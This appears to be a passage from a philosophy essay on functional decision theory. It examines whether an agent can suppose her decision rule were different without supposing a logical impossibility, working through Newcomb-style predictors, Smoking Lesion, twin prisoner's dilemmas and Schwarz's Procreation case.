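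- Its programmers could have added a line that makes it recommend one box in this problem and nowhere else.
- They could have written a program that applies EDT to every problem.
- They could have written the same CDT calculation in another programming language.

The table shows what would change in each case. It also includes the counterpossible that Yudkowsky and Soares would use, applied to CDT instead of FDT.

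| Supposition | Recommendation in Newcomb's problem | Recommendations in other problems | Function the program computes | Other programs that use CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exception for this problem | One box | Unchanged | A different one | Still recommend both boxes |
| EDT instead of CDT | One box | Change wherever EDT and CDT disagree | A different one | Still recommend both boxes |
| Another programming language | Both boxes | Unchanged | The same one | Still recommend both boxes |
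| CDT itself recommends one box | One box | Unclear | The same one | Recommend one box |

Rewriting the program in another language doesn't make the policy supposition true, because the recommendation stays the same. This case is easy to confuse with the others because the result is a different program, and a predictor who looked only for a certain piece of text in the code might even make a different prediction. Kocurek mentions that we may sometimes want to distinguish algorithms that have the same inputs and outputs, but he sets this aside. If a faulty processor turned "both boxes" into "one box", however, the program's behaviour would change even though its code and the function it was meant to compute stayed the same.

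Schwarz's proposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", is true both of the program with the exception and of the one that uses EDT. The difference can matter because a program that had used EDT all along might have made other choices in the past, and might now have a different amount of money or a different reputation. The exception would change none of this until Newcomb's problem came up. Which program we should imagine depends on which possible world is closest, and that isn't obvious. The exception changes less of the program's behaviour, but few programmers would write one.

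Schwarz raises a related difficulty for FDT. Say FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose that it recommends A in the first, does it still recommend B′ in the second? If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different sort of problem. He adds that we have no good account of how to suppose general propositions of this kind, even possible ones. His own proposal can avoid the difficulty if we stipulate that the agent has an exception for the present problem, since the rest of her policy then stays the same by definition. We are then supposing that she computes a different function, which she could have done.

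The contingent suppositions also differ from FDT's in how many agents they affect. Schwarz points out that if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would two-box. If one person had followed a different theory, everyone else would have carried on as before. The supposition that many people had followed a different theory is also contingent. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares theories by imagining that education or public policy makes a whole population follow one of them. But this evaluates a theory from outside, and a single agent deciding what to do has no obvious reason to suppose that everyone else has changed too.

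An agent's general rule can also have causes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes a lesion that affects what people want from one that affects which decision rule they use. The second kind of lesion can change which function a person computes, though not what any given function returns. A causal graph can therefore have an arrow from the lesion to her rule if the variable for the rule is contingent.

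### The rule as a variable in a graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, build graphs with a variable of this sort. An ordinary causal graph for Newcomb's problem has variables for the agent's decision D, the prediction P and her utility U. MacDermott and his colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, marked with a tilde, which determines how the original variable depends on the others. The mechanism of the decision, D̃, is the agent's decision rule, which determines how likely she is to perform each act given what she observes. In problems with a single decision, her rule and her policy amount to the same thing.

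In their graph for Newcomb's problem, D̃ has an arrow to D, because her rule determines her act. It also has an arrow to P̃, the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor responds to her rule. P̃ has an arrow to P, and both P and D have arrows to U. The rule replaces the vague "predisposition" in the usual graph.

We can calculate expected utility by conditioning or intervening on either the act or the rule. MacDermott and colleagues explain two ways to understand an intervention on the rule, using an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. In this game, each player does better by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On the physical understanding, the intervention changes what the code compiles into only on the agent's own machine, so the twin stays the same. On the logical understanding, it changes what the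 code compiles into everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

This gives six theories:

| | Conditioning | Physical intervention | Logical intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the act, given what the agent has observed | EDT: E[U \| D, Obs] | CDT: E[U \| do(D), Obs] | Updateful FDT: E[U \| do(D), Obs] |
| On the rule, without conditioning on observations | Updateless EDT: E[U \| D̃] | Updateless CDT: E[U \| do(D̃)] | FDT: E[U \| do(D̃)] |

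"Obs" stands for the agent's observations, and an "updateless" theory is one that doesn't condition on them. FDT and updateless CDT have the same formula but use different graphs. Their verdicts agree in Newcomb's problem and differ in the twin's dilemma. (The FDT in this table chooses a whole rule. The published formula chooses only what the rule returns for the current observation.)

Updateless CDT comes closest to Schwarz's proposal. In it, we suppose that this agent has a different rule and that everything downstream of the rule changes with it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that we could find the probabilities it needs by assigning decision rules at random to many similar agents and recording how well they do. In Newcomb's problem, we would have to assign the rules before the predictor made her prediction. They know of no comparable way to find the probabilities that FDT needs.

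Updateless EDT also avoids that difficulty, because it needs only correlations between rules and results. MacDermott and colleagues think that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to artificial agents that learn. Its agents' beliefs about their own policies are connected to their beliefs about other agents that work in similar ways. The learning agents can therefore use ordinary Bayesian inference to reason about how their choices relate to what others do, without conditionals about mathematical falsehoods.

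Conditioning on a rule has the same limitation as conditioning on an act, though. An agent who is certain that she has one rule can't condition on having another, but she can still image or intervene on having a different one. Theories that condition on rules therefore suit agents who are still unsure about their own policies.

For such an agent, the twin's dilemma seems to be the hardest case for the contingent reading. If she supposes that only her own rule had been different, her twin's rule stays the same, and she loses the reason to cooperate that FDT gives her. But some contingent changes would have affected them both. Somebody could have written different source code for the two of them, or a bug in a shared compiler could have altered both programs in the same way. So she can suppose that both rules had been different without supposing anything impossible, provided she has a reason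 to suppose a change in something they share instead of a change in herself alone.

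## Whether predictions change when the agent's rule is supposed different

The agent in Newcomb's problem can suppose that she has a different rule, but this gives her a reason to take one box only if the prediction would have been different too. In discussing FDT′, a variant of FDT that they considered and dropped, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a contingent supposition can't ensure a different prediction without reintroducing the impossible supposition.

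### The argument against FDT′

An agent who follows FDT′ has a set F of candidate decision functions. For each function f in F, she works out how much utility she would get if she used f instead of her actual function, d. She then does what the best candidate recommends. The function d carries out this search and isn't a member of F.

The argument against FDT′ in Newcomb's problem has five steps:

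1. The predictor predicts the output of d.
2. When the agent considers f, she has to imagine a prediction that matches what f recommends. Otherwise the contents of the box stay fixed, and functions that recommend both boxes always come out ahead.
3. Imagining that she uses f doesn't change what d returns, so it doesn't change a prediction of d.
4. She must therefore imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f.
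5. For this she has to know how things would be if d behaved differently, which is a counterpossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that they are back where they started.

A minor objection to the fifth step is that predictors make mistakes, so the agent could imagine a possible world in which d recommends one box and the predictor thinks it recommends two. But she would need a reason to imagine that particular mistake, and the obvious reason is that d would have behaved like f.

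The move from the first step to the third is more doubtful. Any good predictor of the agent predicts d, because she in fact uses d. The third step requires that he would still have predicted d if she had used something else, and whether he would have depends on how he makes his predictions.

### A predictor who examines the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor "builds a representation of the agent", such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Kocurek similarly supposes that the predictor has a reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves.

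Suppose Omar scans Clara's brain on Monday, runs a simulation of it on Tuesday, and fills the opaque box on Wednesday if the simulation took one box. Clara chooses on Friday. Omar is right 99% of the time, whoever he scans. Clara uses decision function d, but with a different upbringing she would have used a different one. Omar would then have scanned a different brain and simulated a different function. He would have had no reason to predict what d would choose, since Clara wouldn't have been using it.

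So if Clara's rule had recommended one box, the box would have been full with 99% probability, and her expected payoff would have been $990,000. If it had recommended both, her expected payoff would have been $11,000. These are the figures FDT gives, and she has supposed nothing impossible. The third step of the argument is false in Omar's case.

Whether the prediction changes depends on when the supposed difference in the rule begins. If Clara supposes that her rule changed on Thursday, Omar's scan stays the same, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. For the scan to differ, she has to suppose that she already had the other rule on Monday. FDT needs no such condition, because a function's output isn't tied to a particular time.

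### A predictor who computes the function

A laboratory asks Viktor to prepare the boxes for Newcomb's problem before it has chosen a participant. He finds d in a textbook on decision theory, works out on paper what it returns in the problem, and fills the opaque box if and only if the answer is "one box". His calculations are right 99% of the time. The laboratory then happens to send in Clara, whom Viktor never looks at. She uses d and knows all of this.

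If Clara had used another function, Viktor would have done the same calculation from the same textbook. The box would have had the same contents, so a rule for taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more, and on the contingent reading she should take both. If d is based on this reasoning, Viktor will probably have worked that out, and the opaque box will be empty.

Under FDT, Clara supposes that d itself returns something else. Viktor's calculation would then have come out differently, so she gets the same figures as with Omar and takes one box. The argument against FDT′ succeeds here because a contingent supposition about Clara doesn't change Viktor's result, and a correct calculation of d could not have had a different result.

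The paper itself describes predictors like Viktor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any predictor smart enough to follow their arguments can see that FDT agents take one box. They also imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. A member of one species could predict the other species by thinking about the theory, and no change in either species' history would affect the other.

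This example also casts doubt on one of their footnotes, which says that they introduce a logical object shared by decision-makers only to simplify the exposition, and could instead say that the decision-makers depend on each other. Omar's prediction does depend on Clara, but Viktor's doesn't in any ordinary sense, and only the function connects the two of them. So FDT seems to need the function after all if it is to recommend taking one box in Viktor's laboratory.

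Someone who favours the contingent reading can accept that Clara should take both of Viktor's boxes. Viktor would have prepared the same boxes for anybody, so it seems not to matter that his textbook contains her own function. But the usual argument for one-boxing also applies here. If Viktor worked through many textbooks, and each time the participant happened to use the function in the book, the one-boxers would again end up much richer than the two-boxers. Anyone persuaded by that argument in the original problem has some reason to be persuaded by it here.

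Many predictors would be partly like Omar and partly like Viktor. Suppose one of them finds Clara's name on a list of people who follow FDT and then looks up what FDT recommends. If Clara had followed CDT, her name would not have been on the list, and the prediction would have been different. The prediction would have been the same if she had followed FDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem, because her name would still have been on the list. Both suppositions are contingent, so supposing only that she is "a different kind of agent" doesn't determine what the prediction would have been.

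### Schwarz's proposal compared with FDT′

Schwarz's own proposal is simpler than FDT′, which his post doesn't discuss. His agent supposes that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, without searching through a set of functions or imitating one.

This spares her some difficulties that an FDT′ agent faces. An FDT′ agent evaluates whole functions, so she needs to know which functions belong in F, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that F is "some set". If she evaluates a function by everything that would happen to her if she used it, she may also reject one that gives good advice about the boxes because using it last year would have ruined her.

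Imitating a function is also different from using it. A predictor might scan people and pay only those whose brains don't search through alternative functions. An FDT′ agent works out that she would be rich if she used f, so she imitates f, but she gets nothing because she is still searching. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this predictor unfair, since he rewards a procedure rather than a predicted act. Schwarz's supposition is only about what the agent chooses, so it gives her no reason to expect the money.

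FDT′ is therefore not what Schwarz proposed, and it is a less attractive theory. But the argument about Viktor doesn't depend on FDT′'s search. Whatever function Schwarz's agent uses, someone could compute it from a textbook without looking at her. Both his proposal and FDT′ avoid the argument when the predictor is like Omar.

### What changes along with the function?

The counterpossible reading makes Viktor's prediction change, but it's hard to say what else should change. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might have an exception for these two numbers, in which case some of its usual laws fail. The plus sign might stand for another operation, or "1048" might refer to another number. The supposition that FDT recommends two boxes is unclear in the same way. FDT might have an exception for this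 one input, or use another method to model its alternatives. The name "FDT" might refer to a different theory, or the laws of logic might be different. The post also raises the question of how changing an abstract function could alter what a physical predictor does.

William MacAskill thinks that supposing the agent's rule different would change far too much about the world. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he points out that the laws of nature rely on mathematics. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets a world with no atoms or electrons, and so nothing of value. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, want Clara to imagine an ordinary room with an empty box in it.

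MacAskill also argues that most predictors don't depend on the agent's function. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know what the agent has done before. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick it up. None of these predictors runs or represents her algorithm, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

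The researcher Abram Demski replies, in comments beneath MacAskill's post, that it isn't clear we want to take one box when the prediction method is this weak. That seems right when the prediction is based on nationality. A Scot with a different rule would still be a Scot, so the prediction would be the same and the contingent reading would also recommend taking both boxes. Predictions based on the agent's past choices are a harder case. They would change only if her different rule had also led her to choose differently before, and a rule that differed only in the present problem would not have done so.

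In another of MacAskill's examples, some condition S inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If instead someone inspects S, infers that the agent will take one box, and puts the money there, MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one box. He finds it arbitrary that a person in the causal chain should matter so much. A commenter who worked at MIRI replied that S is still upstream of the decision, so FDT need not switch. On the contingent reading, if we hold S fixed and suppose that the agent's rule had been different, the money stays where it is in both versions. The prediction would change only if the inspector looked at the agent's rule, or at something that rule affects.

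### Is there a fact about what a process computes?

FDT needs a way to tell whether a predictor is computing the agent's function. MacAskill denies that there is any objective fact about this and illustrates the point with two calculators. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we expect none and omits it where we expect one. If we enter 2 + 3, the first shows 5 and the second shows −5.

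The foreign sign may mean what ours means, in which case the second calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, and the two machines run different algorithms. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, in which case the machines run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here and that the rest is interpretation. The same would be true of Clara and a simulation of Clara. Whether FDT recommends that she take one box or both would depend on how the simulation's symbols are interpreted, and nothing makes one interpretation the correct one.

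Most accounts of physical computation, he adds, make the difficulty worse. On these accounts, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, and there are usually many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, in which case the economy would have to change if FDT returned something else, even though it has nothing to do with the boxes.

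Demski grants that this is a serious challenge, and that a good account should not imply that the economy would change. But he thinks other judgments, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are running. If he is right, the problem isn't unique to FDT, though FDT still needs a solution.

Another commenter replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic (relabelling turns one into the other), and that it doesn't matter whether we call their algorithms "the same". If Clara says "one box" and her simulation says "une boîte", she can still compare what happens if they both choose one box with what happens if they both choose two boxes.

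A variant of FDT from 2026, "pragmatic FDT", turns this reply into a procedure. Two functions g and h are isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ such that

h(φ(x)) = φ(g(x))

for every input x that matters. In other words, we get the same result whether we relabel the input and apply h, or apply g and relabel the output. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes the minus sign in the outputs.

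The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for parts of the world that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process. For each one, she works out which choice would be best if her choice also settled what happens there, allowing for the chance that it isn't actually isomorphic to her decision process. If nothing she finds beats CDT's recommendation, she follows CDT.

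Suppose Clara initially thinks that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. CDT then values taking both boxes at $501,000. Let q be the probability that a simulation in the predictor's computer really matches her decision process. Taking one box is worth

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $500,000,

which is more than $501,000 if q is above 0.2%. She doesn't need to be at all sure of the match. The US economy drops out because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could use to her advantage.

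I think this answers the calculator example, but relabelling alone proves very little. If Clara takes one box and a coin lands heads, we can relabel "one box" as "heads", and the two agree. We reject this match because the coin would still have landed heads if she had taken both boxes. That is another "what if" claim, and pragmatic FDT relies on ordinary evidence for such claims. The agent can compare two pieces of code, test them on many inputs for disagreements, or check a predictor's record in randomised trials.

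### What the contingent reading still needs

The contingent reading avoids most of MacAskill's objection. To know whether Omar's prediction would have been different, Clara needs to know whether he would have filled the box if he had scanned a different brain. The answer doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the symbols in his simulation, so she doesn't need to decide whether it runs "the same algorithm" as her brain. Similarly, even if some part of the US economy can be mapped onto d, the economy would have carried on as before if she had used another function.

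The objection may still apply to the description of Clara herself. In Kocurek's formula, her algorithm recommends the option with the highest number. Suppose her brain marks better options with lower numbers and she picks the lowest. If we assume that higher numbers mark better options, her algorithm recommends the opposite of what she does. We can avoid this by interpreting the numbers so that she normally does what her algorithm recommends. Schwarz's proposition doesn't need this fix, because it is only about what she chooses.

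But she does need an account of which systems would have responded if she had been different. This is a causal question, and for Omar we could investigate it by randomly assigning rules, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

In Viktor's laboratory, the tests that pragmatic FDT relies on give conflicting results. FDT goes by the test that compares Clara's function with Viktor's calculation, and the two agree on every problem we try, apart from his occasional slips. The contingent reading goes by what happens when we replace Clara with participants who use other functions, and in that test the boxes do not change.

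## What each reading recommends, case by case

The two readings lead to opposite advice for Clara in Viktor's laboratory, and they also differ on several well-known problems. The table below compares the counterpossible reading with two versions of the contingent one. In one version the agent conditions on her type, meaning which act her rule recommends in the problem, and in the other she intervenes on it.

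| Problem | Counterpossible | Conditioning on type | Intervening on type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | One box if the predictor examined her, otherwise both |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Stay | Stay if Death examined her, otherwise no stable answer |
| Smoking Lesion | Smoke | Refrain if her type is evidence of the lesion, otherwise smoke | Smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, shared origin | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect, unless the change also affects her twin |
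| Twin prisoner's dilemma, independent origins | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Procreation, not taking her existence as given | Procreate | Procreate if her type is evidence of her father's | Don't procreate |
| Transparent Newcomb, taking the full box as given | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Transparent Newcomb, not taking it as given | One box | One box | One box if the predictor examined her |

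The column for conditioning assumes that the agent is still unsure of her type.

### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Kocurek thinks the contingent reading is arguably enough to get the verdicts FDT's advocates want in three problems: one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, staying put in Death in Damascus, and smoking in Smoking Lesion. He makes this claim for imaging, so the relevant test is the last column.

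In Newcomb's problem, the claim is true of Omar, who scans Clara's brain, and false of Viktor, who never looks at her. Conditioning recommends taking one box in both cases. If Clara doesn't yet know what her function recommends, learning that it recommends one box would also give her evidence about how Viktor's calculation came out.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor who chose his city yesterday and cannot change it. She dies if they are in the same city.

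CDT's recommendation here changes as she deliberates. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. On James Joyce's version of CDT, her deliberation settles when she is 50.05% sure of staying, because the two acts are then equally good. If she decides by tossing a coin with that bias, she dies wherever she goes, and almost half the time she also pays a dollar to flee.

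An FDT agent compares dying in Damascus, worth $0, with dying in Aleppo, worth −$1, and stays in Damascus. An agent who intervenes on her type makes the same comparison if Death examined her rule before choosing a city, because he would have chosen Aleppo for someone whose rule was to flee.

But Death need not have examined her in this story. He works from an appointment book, which he might have filled in before she was born. If we suppose that her rule had been different but hold the world before her birth fixed, the entry stays the same. She then has to guess which city he wrote down, and the instability returns. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explicitly allows for such early predictions, since subjunctive dependence isn't sensitive to time. Kocurek's claim therefore needs the same condition here as in Newcomb's problem.

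When Death does examine the agent, the contingent reading can recommend acts that CDT rejects. In a variant by Arif Ahmed, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing is free, but for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose outcome Death can't predict. People whose rule is to buy the coin survive half the time, so the rule is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, while any rule of staying or fleeing without the coin is worth nothing. CDT rejects buying the coin because the causal values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more, which exceeds $499.

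### Smoking Lesion

In Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and smoking, and there is no predictor. In a constructed example, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Half of all people have the lesion. The probability of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. The smoking type makes up 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it.

If the agent conditions on being of the smoking type, her probability of having the lesion rises to 90%. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%, and smoking is worth $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000. If she conditions on being of the refraining type, the probability of the lesion falls to 10%, the chance of escaping cancer is 89.2%, and refraining is worth $892,000. So conditioning favors refraining.

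If she intervenes on her type, the probability of the lesion stays at 50%, and so does her chance of escaping cancer. Smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, so she should smoke. As Kocurek puts it, her decision algorithm doesn't cause or explain a lesion she has had from birth. His claim holds for imaging but not for conditioning.

Intervening seems to yield the better advice in this example. If a government got everyone to refrain, half of them would still have the lesion, half would still get cancer, and everyone would be $1,000 worse off. Sjölander uses Smoking Lesion as a running example and judges decision theories by interventions of this kind. He defends "personal decision theory", on which each agent should maximise a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility.

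An argument that Yudkowsky and Soares use for another purpose also supports intervening on one's type. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. One would take effect before the prediction and make her take one box in Newcomb's problem. The other would take effect before the cancer spreads and stop her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. She would accept the first and decline the second, so the problems must differ in a way that matters for choice. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to subjunctive dependence. But a binding commitment is an ordinary, contingent change in what the agent will do. It makes her better off only in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to it and the lesion doesn't.

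### Does the lesion act on the rule or on the desires?

The constructed example doesn't explain why people with the lesion are more often of the smoking type. They might love smoking more or make decisions differently.

Suppose that the lesion affects only desires, and that the agent can tell she loves smoking. Her love of smoking is already evidence that she has the lesion. Among people who love smoking as much as she does, those whose rule recommends it have the lesion no more often than the others. Conditioning on her rule therefore doesn't change the probability of the lesion, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking. This is a form of the "tickle defence" that Ellery Eells proposed for EDT, where the tickle is the urge she notices. *When to take one box, when to take two* replies that someone who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion situation, one that could help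 us choose between EDT and CDT.

The other possibility in the paper is that the lesion affects the decision rule. In that case, even an agent who knew her own desires perfectly would learn something about the lesion from her rule, and conditioning would recommend refraining.

Ahmed thinks this suggestion is absurd. A realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of it. EDT and CDT both advise those people to smoke if they enjoy it, so a lesion that only turned evidential decision theorists into causal ones would not make them smoke more. The lesion would have to promote smoking in some way other than by changing their decision rule. This is a good objection to the suggestion as an account of how a real lesion would work, but we can still imagine a population in which everybody knows about the lesion and only the decision rule makes a difference to whether people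 smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They argue that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. For the correlation to hold, an EDT agent has to live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know this or know her own desires.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a case in which a lesion affects the rule. People decide whether to shoot a despot, and the lesion gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, not shooting is worth 0, and 20% of people have the lesion. The paper supposes that the lesion affects which of two algorithms a person has. One sometimes shoots regardless of what FDT recommends, the other sometimes abstains regardless, and otherwise both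 follow FDT. FDT's output matters only when they follow it, and shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

Intervening on one's type also gives shooting a value of 2, but conditioning on being of the shooting type gives it a value of about −17. The value is lower because, in the original description, 80% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of the others do, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion.

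A trait can also be related to a person's type without causing it. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats being a psychopath as a matter of what a person would do in various circumstances. On that view, if the agent supposes that her function returns "press", she is supposing that she is a psychopath, so she doesn't press. The contingent reading gives the same result, even for an agent who only intervenes. Being the type who would press is part of what it is to be a psychopath, so she can suppose that she is that type without having to reason back to a cause.

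### Twins with a shared origin

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. On the counterpossible reading, the agent compares the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where both defect, so she cooperates.

If she supposes only that her own rule had been different, her twin's choice stays the same and she gets $1,000 more by defecting. This wouldn't trouble Schwarz, who thinks defecting is right anyway, but it matters to anyone who hopes to get FDT's verdicts from a contingent supposition.

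The recommendation can depend on how the twins came to be alike. Say a laboratory copies an agent on Monday, and the original and the copy play on Friday. If the original supposes that she had a different rule before Monday, her copy would have had it too. But if the copy supposes that her own rule had been different, the original's rule stays the same. Under intervention on type, the original should therefore cooperate and the copy should defect, which is odd advice for two people whose situations are otherwise the same.

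The oddity disappears if neither knows which she is. Each then thinks there is a one-half chance that she is the original and that the other's choice will follow hers. Cooperating is worth

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × p × $1,000,000,

where p is the probability that the original cooperates if the agent herself is the copy. Defecting is worth

½ × $1,000 + ½ × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

Cooperating is better by $499,000 for every value of p. So two perfect twins who can't tell which of them came first can have a reason to cooperate without supposing anything impossible.

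Often neither twin is a copy of the other. For example, two robots may leave a factory with the same program. Each then has a reason to cooperate only if it reasons back to the factory and supposes that the engineers had written a different program for both.

However, reasoning back to the causes of one's rule causes trouble in Smoking Lesion if the lesion affects people's rules. The agent could say, "If I had been of the refraining type, that would probably have been because I didn't have the lesion." She then gets the same figures as she would by conditioning, so she refrains. An agent who always reasons this way will cooperate with the other robot and refrain from smoking, while one who never does will defect and smoke. An FDT agent cooperates and smokes, because a lesion can't affect what a function returns.

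The contingent reading can match FDT in both problems if the lesion acts only on desires. Tracing the agent's rule back then leads to the engineers in one problem and to nothing relevant in the other. Ahmed's objection would therefore help the contingent reading, because it implies that a realistic lesion doesn't work through the rule. If the lesion did work through the rule, we would need some other reason to trace the rule back to the engineers but not to the lesion.

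The counterpossible reading is harder to apply to twins who are only roughly alike. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that we can't say whether one such twin would have a different algorithm if the other did. Its examples are a brother, an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of the AI model Claude.

A comment on the essay offers a partial answer. If we can prove that translating one twin's program into the other's never changes its behaviour, we can infer that they will choose alike, even if one sits in a red room and the other in a blue one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also counts two algorithms as equivalent only if somebody can construct the equivalence. That may work for a translated program, but nobody can prove that two brothers will choose alike. We can at least ask a factual question about them on the contingent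 reading, such as whether a different upbringing would have changed both.

### Twins who reached the same rule independently

Reasoning back to a shared origin doesn't help if there isn't one, as with the two species that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an alien, and she knows that the alien arrived at her decision rule independently and has the same information she does.

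On the counterpossible reading, she should cooperate, just as she would with a copy of herself. Conditioning gives the same answer as long as she is unsure what their shared rule recommends. If she intervenes on her own type, the alien's choice stays the same and she should defect.

She could look further back and ask why they both arrived at this rule. Perhaps they did because the arguments for it are good. Then to suppose that they had both arrived at a different rule, she could suppose that the arguments had favoured that one. But whether an argument is valid is not contingent, so this would be another counterpossible. She could suppose instead that each of them had made a mistake. That is possible, but two independent mistakes would be a coincidence, and she has no reason to suppose both.

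A problem similar to the alien case comes up in the comments on Schwarz's post, where a commenter describes three identical autopilots that control a plane by majority vote. Schwarz replaces them with three human pilots, who needn't be clones but who reach their conclusions from the same data. The pilots can continue to their destination or divert to the nearest airport. Diverting would be better if cosmic rays have affected one of them, but the chance of that is tiny.

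Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and if they disagree, something is probably wrong with one of them. So each has a reason to vote to divert, and if they all do, the plane never reaches its destination even though nothing is wrong. Schwarz says that intuitively they should vote to carry on. EDT recommends this too, but CDT seems not to, and he finds this perplexing at first glance. He adds that such a problem would be relatively easy to set up.

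Intervening on one pilot's type gives the same result as CDT if the pilots trained separately, because the other two would vote as before. I think this is a more serious problem for the contingent reading than the alien case is, since even Schwarz, who otherwise favours CDT, is drawn to the other answer. If the pilots all learned their rule at one flying school, they can suppose that the school had taught something else. But it seems strange that how they should vote would depend on where they trained.

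### Procreation

Schwarz invented a case in which the counterpossible reading seems to make too much depend on the agent's choice. An agent wonders whether to have a child. She is sure a child would make her life miserable, though she would rather have a miserable life than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Let not existing be worth 0 to her, a miserable life 80 and a good life 100. Suppose that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 50% chance that she had never existed. Not having a child is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and having one is worth 80, so FDT recommends having a child and living miserably. If she supposes only that her own type had been different, her father's choice stays the same, so not having a child is worth 100 and she should not have one.

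Schwarz uses the case to show that an agent following FDT considers more than the consequences of her own dispositions, since she also has to suppose that FDT recommended something different to her father. On the contingent reading, she doesn't have to suppose this unless she got her rule from her father and reasons back from her rule to his, as the robot reasoned back to the factory.

Several commenters deny that the case makes sense. One wrote in 2019 that it leads to an infinite regress. The father would have had a child, and so made himself miserable, only if he too had reason to think that his existence depended on the choice, and the same goes for the grandfather. If some first ancestor had no such reason, he would have had no child and none of the others would exist. Another commenter argued in 2022 that the father and the agent don't face the same problem, since the father's existence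 doesn't depend on the choice in the way the agent's does, and that their decisions therefore aren't linked.

Schwarz replied that his cases are probabilistic, so nothing in them is impossible. He stipulated only that the agent has reason to believe the father faced the same choice, not that the father did. He says CDT and EDT can analyse the situation without paradox, and he asks to see a proper application of FDT rather than remarks about "entanglement".

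His reply seems to save the case, because what an agent should do depends on what she has reason to believe, even if that belief is false. But the 2022 objection shows how much FDT's verdict depends on the details. In FDT the agent supposes a different output for one particular set of inputs. If her father had different beliefs about his own origins, his inputs were different, and it isn't clear that his choice would have changed. For FDT to recommend having a child, she has to think it fairly likely that his inputs were the same as hers, or that the outputs for similar inputs would change together.

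A third objection is that the comparison between theories is unfair, since the father follows FDT whichever theory the agent follows. A CDT agent can choose a good life, whereas an FDT agent who chose it would probably not exist. We could make the comparison fairer by stipulating that father and child always follow the same theory, in which case many CDT agents would never exist. This bears on which theory produces happier people, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's question of why the father's choice should matter to somebody who already exists.

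The agent knows that she exists. If she takes this as given, not having a child is worth 100 and having one is worth 80 on every reading. So FDT's verdict requires her both to suppose a different output for her father and to set aside her knowledge that she exists.

### Transparent Newcomb

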